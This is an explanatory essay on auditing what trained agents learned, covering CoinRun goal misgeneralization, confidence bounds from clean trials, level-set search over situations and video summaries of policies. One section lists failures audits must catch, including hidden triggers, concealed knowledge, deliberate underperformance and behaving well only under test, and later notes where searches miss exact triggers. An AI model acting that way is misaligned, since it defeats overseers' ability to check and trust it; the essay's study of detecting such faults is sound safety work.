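# Behavioral summaries versus internal inspection for checking what an agent has learned

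## What an audit of a trained agent must establish

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Some agents play video games or steer robots. Others are language models that write text, run commands and call other software to finish a task. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Engineers seldom write a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, they let the agent act many times, score its actions with a number called the reward, and use an algorithm to adjust the policy so that the reward rises.

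The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action, so they change with every input. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent; for a language-model agent, this is the transcript. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent met in training and how often it met each.

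An auditor wants to know what a trained agent has learned, preferably before anyone relies on it. The auditor can observe the agent from outside and write a behavioral summary, which is a small set of trajectories, clusters or written statements meant to tell a person how the agent behaves. This requires only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. The other method is internal inspection, the study of activations or weights. It requires white-box access, which also lets the auditor read and change activations and weights. How much white-box access outside auditors should get is disputed.

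### Two questions an audit can ask

An auditor may ask what the agent will do in given situations or what produces that behavior. The auditor can predict behavior correctly without understanding the mechanism, as long as the new situations resemble the ones already seen. Understanding the mechanism matters most when the new situations are different.

The word "goal" can describe an agent's behavior or something represented inside its network. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model performs the matching task well in some setting without further tuning. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. In this sense, "the agent pursues the coin" describes only behavior, and several goals may fit that behavior equally well. It doesn't establish whether anything in the network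 corresponds to one of them. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is several years old and very small by current standards, but it is easy to follow in full. It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives reward. A level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin, or has played for 1,000 time steps.

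In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated game levels. Every level had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped gaps, but it generally ignored the coin, which was its intended goal, and ran to the end of the level.

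How often it missed the coin turns out to be a poor guide to what it had learned. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Taken alone, that number might suggest a coin-seeking agent that is a bit clumsy. But a crude policy that only cycles through moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, because the coin often lies in the way. The small remainder could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and dead ends. (The paper comes from a company promoting its own training method, and its baseline differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.)

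In a more informative test, Shah and colleagues trained the agent from ten random starting points, evaluated each result on 1,000 episodes, and made the coin invisible. The reward hardly changed, so the agent was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent skipped the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the agent may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

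"It goes to the end of the level" is still ambiguous, since the agent might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these two readings by examining both the network's internals and the agent's behavior. Their training method gives the network two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

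The actor had learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall". An auditor who read only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall, and watching only ordinary levels would not have shown which of the two goals the agent was following. I take this as an early warning against trusting either kind of evidence on its own, though it comes from one small network.

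Moving the coin can also make an agent fail because it can no longer act competently, which is a different fault from pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell these faults apart. Their method compares how probable a trajectory is under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies. If the first probability is larger, the behavior counts as goal-directed. They tested this on constructed trajectories in a small grid. A path that headed efficiently to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start got 0.0674. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice auditors judge an agent's competence by observing its behavior.

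### Why training-like tests cannot separate two goals

Testing the CoinRun agent on 10,000 new levels would not have shown whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level if every level had the coin at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing, for a true goal and a proxy goal, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal. The paper gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same score.

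A few distinguishing levels may not be enough either. If the return in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Such a policy can pass if training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for training, but the same arithmetic applies to an auditor who looks only at an average test score. This is a reason to search for distinguishing levels deliberately and report the results on them separately.

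Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the intended objective and some other objective have exactly the same optimal policies across all the distributions used in training, but in some situations outside those distributions, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very badly on the intended one. Then a training method that may output any agent optimal in training may output one that pursues the other objective in the new situations.

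An agent that is optimal for the other objective everywhere is also optimal for the intended objective in training, because the two objectives agree there. The training method may therefore output this agent, even though it does badly by the intended objective outside training. An auditor whose tests come from the training distributions can't distinguish it from an agent that is optimal for the intended objective either, since both get perfect scores.

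The lemma establishes that a wrong goal is possible but gives no probability for it. It requires perfect performance in training, exact agreement between the objectives, and a training method that favors none of the agents that meet the standard over the others. Real training does favor some. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level, and those agents could then handle a coin anywhere.

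An auditor might instead rely on known tendencies of training, which show some structure. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. In 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Shape affected the agents' preferences more than color did, and preferences from an early stage of training often survived a later stage with a different goal.

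But Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a maze of their own. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. General tendencies suggest which wrong goals to test for, but they do not replace the test.

### What clean trials prove

Auditors often report that an agent did nothing wrong in some number of trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent.

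*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. No harmful output in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57 percent, and none in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14 percent. A model that produces harm once in a thousand prompts would still have a 73.1 percent chance of producing no harmful output on StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 prompts. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes more than 2,995 prompts.

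The bound holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. Three hundred clean CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would put the failure rate on such levels below about 1 percent, but would not bound the rate on levels with the coin elsewhere. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. Mixing in a few unusual cases therefore does not help much. If only 10 of the 300 levels had moved coins, ten clean results would still allow a failure rate of about 26 percent on that kind of level.

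Independence is hard to get. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents tested from prepared intermediate states, lists ways the bounds can fail: the prepared states may differ from those the agent reaches in deployment, attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may improve from one attempt to the next. Counts in published results also refer to different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly in the formula as the number of independent trials, and a "0%" reported without a count supports no bound.

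### The failures an audit must catch

An audit has to be able to catch at least these failures:

- A rare trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, sets off behavior that ordinary tests almost never show.
- The agent pursues a wrong goal that leads to the same behavior as the right one in usual situations.
- The agent conceals knowledge, giving answers that leave out or contradict what its network represents.
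- The agent deliberately underperforms, scoring lower on a test than it could.
- The agent behaves well only under test.

More trials make an auditor more likely to find a rare trigger, but even thousands may not be enough. If the trigger appears in one input out of 100,000, 3,000 random trials have about a 3 percent chance of including it. To detect a wrong goal, choosing the right situations to test matters far more than testing many.

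Concealed knowledge is hard to audit because the auditor may not know the right answer either. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two policies give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer cannot check those answers.

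A model that deliberately underperforms can get the same low score as one that lacks the ability. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it perform well, so under their definition a low score alone doesn't establish whether the model is capable. If a model behaves well only when tested, the 3/n bound doesn't carry over to deployment, however many trials are run, because the trials come from a different distribution. A related term is evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents or says that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behavior.

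To test whether an audit method catches such failures, researchers need agents with known faults. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. In a simple case, researchers trained the CoinRun agent with the coin always in one place so that it could learn a wrong goal. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it with the access and time the rules allow. Because the organizers know the flaw, they can score wrong diagnoses as well as missed ones.

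## Searching for situations that produce a chosen behavior

To tell whether the CoinRun agent heads for the coin or for the end of the level, an auditor needs levels where the coin is not at the end. Random testing may take a long time to produce such a situation, and for most agents nobody knows in advance what it looks like. Level-set search is a deliberate way to find it. The auditor writes a behavior function, a formula that assigns a number to a trajectory, such as its jerkiness or distance to a goal. The auditor then picks a value, and an algorithm searches for situations in which the agent's trajectory has that value. (In mathematics, a level set is the set of all inputs that give a function the same output, like the points on one contour line of a map.) The algorithm only has to run the agent in chosen situations and record what happens, so black-box access and a simulator are enough.

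### What random testing and worst-case search miss

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulated highway scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the researchers add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. When they drew these errors at random, they found no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours of computing. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate in this scene is below about 0.15 percent, but these episodes don't show what a collision would look like.

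Warner and colleagues then used adaptive stress testing, in which a second agent is trained by reinforcement learning to cause collisions with errors that are as probable as possible. Of 300 episodes, 94.6 percent ended in a collision, but this rate reflects how well the search finds collisions and is very weak evidence about the truck's safety. The method tends to settle on variations of one pattern, and its errors were far less probable than those from another method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors sampled so far (an average log-probability of −2,870 against −1,491). The generative method produced only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied. In four of the nine, even the truck's hardest braking couldn't have prevented the crash, so they count only five as planner failures.

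The same trade-off appears in tests of robot arms. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They varied 25 parameters of simulated scenes, including object positions, lighting and camera angle. Sampling near the default scenes missed those further away. A search that maximized failures found scenes clustered around a few configurations. Sampling evenly across the allowed range gave mostly scenes where the robot failed every time. For one of the three models, it found no scene with both successes and failures in 3,200 runs.

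One search method divides the possible scenes into cells and looks for a high failure rate in each cell, so finding a new kind of failure counts for more than repeating an old one. The model π0.5 succeeded in 98.4 percent of runs on the default tasks but in only 38 percent on scenes this search found. The method defines the cells using the model's activations at the start of a run, so it needs access to the model's internals even though it scores behavior. *FATE-VLA* (2026) likewise reports that a search combining variety with predictions of failure found more failures, and more varied ones, on four such models.

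These methods are all designed to find failures. An auditor who wants to know what an agent has learned also needs to see ordinary behavior and have some control over how unusual the situations can be.

### Level sets of a classifier

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, first built such a search for image classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each possible label. An auditor might ask for images of handwritten digits that the classifier finds equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The method starts from a prior, here a probability distribution over realistic images, and combines it with the request by Bayes' rule:

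p(x | f(x) = p\*) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = p\* | x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the classifier's output and p\* is the output the auditor chose. An image gets a high posterior probability if it is realistic and produces that output.

Hardly any image produces exactly that output, so a sampler moving at random would almost never find one and would get no signal when it came close. Booth and colleagues therefore treat the output as if someone had measured it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05, so that a near miss receives some credit.

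Only 12 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were ambiguous between two digits, and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. The search found ambiguous images for 38 pairs. The test set was also a poor guide to the classifier's confident mistakes, because 60 of the 84 images it seemed to get confidently wrong were mislabeled. In a separate set of computer-drawn scenes, the search found one with only cylinders and cubes for which the classifier reported a sphere with 97.1 percent confidence. Removing a small red cylinder lowered that confidence to 0.1 percent.

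### The same search for robot controllers

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, extended the method to controllers, the programs that decide how a robot moves. A task t now takes the place of the image, for example a target position and a layout of obstacles. The prior π(t) states how likely each task is where the robot will work. The controller turns the task into a trajectory τ, and the behavior function gives a value b(τ, t). For a target value b\*, the widened posterior is

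p(t, τ | b̂ = b\*) ∝ N(b\*; b(τ, t), σ²) · p(τ | t) · π(t)

where b̂ is the behavior value with noise added and N is the normal density. The first factor is large when the behavior is close to the target. The other two are large when the trajectory is one the controller tends to produce and the task is one the robot is likely to meet.

In Bayes-TrEx, the user has to choose σ by hand. That is awkward for robots, because a sensible width for a path measured in centimeters is a hundred times too large for the same path in meters. RoCUS asks instead for a volume α between 0 and 1, and sets σ so that

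∫ p(b) db = α, with b running from b\* − √3σ to b\* + √3σ

where p(b) is the distribution of behavior values over ordinary tasks, which the user estimates by running the controller on tasks from the prior. The √3 appears because a uniform distribution with standard deviation σ reaches √3σ to either side of its middle. If this uniform distribution replaced the normal one, the search would amount to running random tasks and keeping the fraction α whose behavior came closest to the target. A small α therefore gives pure but unusual examples, and a large α gives typical but diluted ones.

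This is the matching mode, used for a target such as a one-hour commute. When the auditor wants as much of a behavior as possible, there is no finite target, so the maximal mode first rescales the behavior b. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get b₀, then computes β = 1/(1 + e^(−b₀)), which lies between 0 and 1. It uses β = 1 as the target and sets σ so that the values of β between 1 − √3σ and 1 have total probability α. To find situations that minimize a behavior, the auditor reverses the sign of b.

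The sampler is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw from a distribution when one can only compare the probabilities of two points. For a controller that always acts the same way on the same task, it works as follows:

1. Compute σ from α and start from a random task t.
2. Propose a new task by changing t slightly, for example by shifting each obstacle a little.
3. Run the controller on the new task, measure its behavior, and compute the posterior weight of the new task, p_new, and of the current one, p.
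4. Compute a = (p_new · p_rev)/(p · p_for), where p_for is the probability of proposing the new task from the current one and p_rev is the probability of the opposite proposal.
5. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is less than a, move to the new task. Otherwise stay, and record the current task once more.
6. Repeat from step 2 many times, then discard the early samples, which still depend on the starting point.

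If the controller acts partly at random, the sampler treats the controller's random numbers as part of the task and proposes new ones with each new task. Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per search and discarded the first 5,000. Each search took one to three hours on a consumer computer with one graphics card.

### One decision worked out

Suppose the behavior values on ordinary tasks are spread uniformly from 0 to 10, and the auditor chooses α = 0.1 and a target of 5. The density is 0.1 everywhere, so the interval of width 2√3σ has probability 0.1 · 2√3σ. Setting this equal to α gives σ = 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, and the interval runs from 4.5 to 5.5.

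Suppose the current task gives a behavior of 5.3 and the proposed task gives 5.5. Since 2σ² is 1/6, the normal factor is proportional to exp(−6(b − 5)²), which is 0.583 for the current task and 0.223 for the proposed one. If both tasks are equally likely under the prior and the proposals are symmetric, a = 0.223/0.583 = 0.38. With u = 0.6, the sampler stays at the current task. But if the proposed task is twice as likely to occur in practice, a doubles to 0.77, and with the same u the sampler accepts the slightly worse match because that task is more common.

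If the auditor asks for a value of 15, which this agent never produces, the rule for σ increases it to about 3.5 so that the interval can still cover a tenth of the runs. The sampler then returns tasks with values near the top of the ordinary range. Someone who doesn't compare these values with the target could mistake the tasks for examples of the requested behavior.

### What the search revealed about three kinds of controller

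In the first experiment of Zhou and colleagues, a point-shaped robot crosses a square arena from the lower left to the upper right, past obstacles built around 15 random points. In the second, an arm with seven joints reaches for a target on either side of a divider under a table. They compared a planner that grows a random tree of collision-free paths, a neural network, and a dynamical system, which is a formula that steers the robot toward the target and around obstacles. The network learned the arena task by imitating the planner's smoothed paths and the arm task by reinforcement learning.

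The table gives the average behavior on ordinary tasks, followed by the average on the sampled ones.

| Behavior and target | Dynamical system | Neural network | Tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: deviation from a straight line, 0 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: distance to obstacles, maximum | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: travel of the hand, 0 | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

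All the averages moved in the requested direction. The imitating network moved least on the first behavior and stayed far from the target of zero, so its samples show the straightest paths it tends to take, which are still not straight.

The layouts of the sampled tasks are more informative than the averages. For the tree planner, the straightest runs came from arenas with an open diagonal corridor, as expected. For the dynamical system, the corridor also tended to have obstacles at both ends. The system's formula keeps steering the robot around obstacles it has already passed, and when obstacles are at the ends, this flaw happens to keep the robot on course.

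The imitating network mostly passed to the left of the obstacles, although nothing in its architecture favors a side. Many independent restarts of the sampler gave the same result, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself. The network also drove very close to obstacles, because the smoothing step had produced demonstrations that did the same. A success rate would not have shown either tendency, and both could matter on a real robot with imprecise motors.

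On the arm, the search helped repair a design fault. The dynamical system reached every target when it controlled the hand alone, but fewer than 15 percent when it had to move the whole arm. The low rate revealed a problem, and to locate its cause the researchers searched for targets where the hand ended closest to its goal. All of them lay on the left. This helped trace the problem to the formula, which kept the hand clear of the divider but took no account of the forearm and elbow. These caught on the divider's edge, more often on the right because of how the joints are arranged. Zhou and colleagues widened the clearance around the edge from 10 to 20 centimeters. They report a drastic improvement, with successful targets on both sides, but give no new success rate.

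They also compared RoCUS with a simpler method that runs random tasks and keeps the few with the most extreme behavior. With few tasks, the examples were too weak to show the diagonal corridor. When the method ran many tasks, the examples clustered around the single most extreme case and didn't show the obstacles at the ends of the corridor.

### Applying the search to the coin agent

An auditor could use the same method on the CoinRun agent. Positions along the level run from 0 at the start to 100 at the end. Progress toward the coin is the agent's distance from it when the run starts minus its distance when the run stops. Progress toward the end of the level is defined the same way, and b is progress toward the coin minus progress toward the end of the level.

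Suppose the coin is at 80 and the agent runs past it to the end, at 100. It started 80 units from the coin and stopped 20 units beyond it, so its progress toward the coin is 60. Its progress toward the end is 100, so b is −40. If the agent takes the coin, the level stops there, both kinds of progress are 80, and b is 0. Whenever the agent runs past the coin, b is minus twice the distance it overshot.

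When the coin is at the end of the level, b is 0 for every policy. If the auditor uses the training levels as the prior, b never varies, so it cannot guide the search, and the maximal mode would have to divide by a standard deviation of zero. The prior must include levels where the coin has been moved, but it should exclude levels where no agent could reach the coin, since failing to reach it there is not evidence about the agent's goals.

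The search mode also affects which levels are found. Searching for the lowest b favors levels with the coin close to the start, which look least like the training levels. Searching for a target of −40 gives levels with the coin at about 80 that the agent still runs past. These failures are more troubling because the levels differ so little from those in training. A value of 0 remains ambiguous because the agent may have sought the coin, bumped into it, or died before reaching it. Watching the runs would identify the deaths, and repeating the other runs with an invisible coin would help distinguish seeking the coin from bumping into it.

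### Finding levels that distinguish goals without naming the wrong one

This behavior function works only because someone already suspected that the agent was heading for the end of the level. Regret, the best return any policy could get in a level minus the return this agent gets, is more general. It can reveal that an agent is neglecting the true goal even if nobody has guessed what the agent pursues instead.

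Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to choose training levels in three maze games. In the first, cheese usually lies in the corner; in the second, it usually lies on a dish; in the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and chests usually outnumber keys. When trained on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal unless levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10 percent of the total in the first and third games, or about 1 percent in the second. Searching for high-regret levels usually raised the share of these distinguishing levels well above its starting value. In the first game, a starting share of 1 percent was then enough for every version of the method to avoid teaching the wrong goal. An auditor can use the same search without training the agent on the levels it finds.

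In the experiments, one version of the search could only reuse levels that had already appeared at random, so it could not find a kind of level that never appeared. Another version made small edits to levels. It kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original set contained no distinguishing levels, as long as the edits could create them.

Regret is also hard to measure, because the best possible return is usually unknown. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely got a high return by luck in the distinguishing levels, so their estimated regret there was small even though their true regret was large. With this estimate, the level-editing search did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers computed the best return exactly, the search worked well in all three games.

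In a small enough environment, the auditor can test every situation instead of searching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze fixed, moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, and colored a map of those positions by the agent's return. The map showed where the agent still went for the cheese.

Brown and Young did something similar for preferences between objects. Their 276 test environments cover every pair of 24 objects (four colors and six shapes), and they ran each agent 100 times in each environment, or 27,600 episodes per agent. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. One color and two shapes had never appeared on a training goal. There were 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 trained on two goals in turn. Including agents that also saw distracting objects in training, the total was 298.

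They then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training on one object raises the value of others according to their similarity to it, which they estimated from the agents' choices. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, the published similarity numbers imply that an agent trained only on red crosses should value a blue cross about 63 percent as much as a red cross, and a red ring about 25 percent as much. An auditor of such an agent would do well to test crosses of other colors first.

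Although fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture order effects properly. The study covers one network design in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each training history.

### How the search fails and how to notice

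The hardest failure to notice is a behavior that nobody thought to write a function for, because the search returns nothing about it and gives no warning. Booth and colleagues caution that a lack of bad samples doesn't prove a system free of defects, and that users may come to trust it too much. General functions such as regret or the failure rate help, but they can also miss behaviors. Zhao and colleagues set a scene's score to zero if the robot fails in all four runs, because the scene may be impossible. But an agent with a wrong goal might also fail every time in the scenes that reveal the goal, and this rule would discard those scenes. An auditor looking for wrong goals should instead check whether some other policy can succeed in those scenes.

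If the prior is wrong, the search samples situations that are typical under the prior but not in actual use. Warner and colleagues assumed that truck sensor errors are normally distributed and grow with distance, without measuring real sensors. They treated these errors as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. The collisions they found are therefore likely or unlikely only under that assumption. Comparing sampled situations with records from actual use can expose such a mismatch, as can repeating the search with a different prior to see whether the conclusion changes.

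The simulator may also leave out whatever triggers the behavior. Zhao and colleagues kept the written instruction fixed, so their search could not find failures that depend on the instruction's wording. Auditors can detect some omissions by repeating a few sampled tasks on the real system and checking whether the behavior matches.

Even if the simulator contains the trigger, the search may get no guidance toward it. When an agent misbehaves only on seeing one exact phrase, the behavior function has the same value everywhere else, so the sampler explores the prior much like random testing. This method suits behaviors that emerge gradually as the situation changes. For language-model agents, auditors often have another model write the test prompts, but this approach has the same difficulty with exact triggers.

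A sampler can also get stuck in one region. In the arm experiment, the sampler found successful targets only on the left, which would also happen if it were stuck there. But the proposals were wide enough to cross the gap between the two sides, and the samples covered both sides after the repair, which is evidence against that explanation. Auditors can check for this problem by starting several searches from different places to see whether the results agree, and by plotting the behavior values over time to see whether the sampler keeps moving.

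Agreement between samples is harder to interpret in a search for the worst case. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports that the worst scenarios for the controllers it examined clustered around a few recurring flaws. One controller, for example, kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. This repetition helps in repairing the flaw, but the search favors the same weakness wherever it appears, so it may miss milder flaws of other kinds.

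When failures are common enough to find by random sampling, auditors can compare the failures a search finds with the randomly sampled ones. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) made this comparison for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows its sampling around the most dangerous cases. The method produced too many of some rare failures, too few of others, and in one scenario none.

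When a search finds nothing, the auditor needs to know whether the behavior is absent or the sampler is weak. Booth and colleagues had this problem when they searched with a generator of sharp, realistic digits and almost never found an ambiguous one. They trained a second classifier to give two labels nearly equal probability on every digit, and ran the same search on it. The search succeeded for all ten pairs of labels they tried, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely produces such ties on sharp images. But the test was easy, because about one image in ten was a target in each search. Nearly every image of a 0, for example, produced a tie between 0 and 1. A classifier that produces ties on only a few images would have been a harder test, because the sampler would have had to find targets as rare as the ones it had missed.

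## Selecting and grouping trajectories into a summary

A search can leave an auditor with thousands of trajectories, too many to watch. To make a behavioral summary, the auditor can select a few clips, or group similar trajectories and describe each group. Either way, the summary omits most of the recorded behavior, and the choice of method affects what it omits.

### Clips chosen by importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a way of picking clips that later studies still use as the standard comparison. It relies on Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

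I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

In an invented situation from Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, a ghost is just to the player's left. The Q-values are 120 for moving up, 115 for right and −40 for left, so the importance is 160. In a second invented situation, the player is in a quiet corridor full of pellets, with Q-values of 300 for left and 290 for right. The importance is only 10, although the agent expects much more reward there.

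The algorithm plays simulated games and keeps a running list of the most important situations so far. At each step it computes I(s) and adds the new situation if the list has room. Otherwise, the new situation replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. Each entry carries a clip of the surrounding steps, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer. Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, including ten steps after the important moment. To prevent overlaps, the algorithm ignores the 50 steps after each addition, so it can miss a very important moment that closely follows a less important one.

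Five clips of nearly identical ghost encounters would be a poor summary. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new situation only with the most similar one on the list, and replaces that one if the new situation is more important. Suppose the list holds two ghost encounters scoring 160 and 150 and a power pellet scoring 60, and a new ghost encounter scores 155. The original algorithm drops the power pellet, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV drops the encounter scoring 150 if that is the one the new encounter most resembles.

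Amir and Amir showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents of differing skill and asked them to choose one to play on their behalf. People chose the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random clips or the first clips of a game. Their choices improved further with the more diverse clips.

The formula's result depends on which actions the game offers. The Atari version of Pac-Man has nine actions. Several are redundant, and agents often ignore these and give them low Q-values. For that game, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) measures importance as the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. By this measure, the ghost encounter scores 5 and the quiet corridor 10, which reverses the ranking of the two invented situations.

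HIGHLIGHTS produces a video, but it is not a black-box method, because it relies on Q-values, which an auditor cannot read off by watching the game. Q-values are also the agent's own estimates, so they reflect whatever goal it has learned. Since the CoinRun critic's estimates did not noticeably depend on the coin, Q-values derived from them would hardly distinguish between taking the coin and running past it. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore probably skip the moment that reveals the wrong goal and choose clips of the agent dodging enemies.

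An auditor with a simulator can avoid this problem. From each situation, the auditor tries every action, lets the agent continue, and adds up the reward the designers intended, so a missed coin would get a high score. This takes many extra runs but no access to the network.

### Clips chosen by other criteria

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, pick out several other kinds of moments: situations the agent meets very often or very rarely, situations where its choice of action is consistent or erratic, and local highs and lows in expected reward. They also find the most likely sequence of actions from a low to a high, which shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

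To measure how erratic the agent is in a situation, they use

ξ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

where N is the number of actions and pᵢ is the share of visits on which the agent took action i. If it takes four actions equally often, ξ is 1. If it takes one of them 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, ξ is about 0.12. Sequeira and Gervasio allow these counts to include training, which can reveal what the agent found hard to learn. An auditor who wants to describe the finished policy should count only runs made after training.

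They tested the criteria on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs. One agent had well-tuned settings. A second could see cars from too far away, which simulated a badly calibrated sensor. A third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others. Each agent played 2,000 test games, with three lives per game and at most 100 moves per level.

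| Agent | Mean level reached | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Sees too far | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fears water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Ranking the agents by river deaths alone would put them in exactly the wrong order. The water-fearing agent never died in the river, but it never got past the first level either. Sequeira and Gervasio had people judge the agents from video summaries. Summaries that showed only good moments or only bad ones gave people wrong expectations, while clips of frequent and infrequent situations gave a more accurate idea of an agent's general ability.

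### Clips where two agents disagree

An auditor often wants to compare an agent with another, such as an earlier version. Separate summaries may not help, because two competent agents can rate the same moments as important and act alike in them. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, choose moments where the agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks which action the other agent would take. If the two agents' actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps, and then the simulator returns to the point where they disagreed. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

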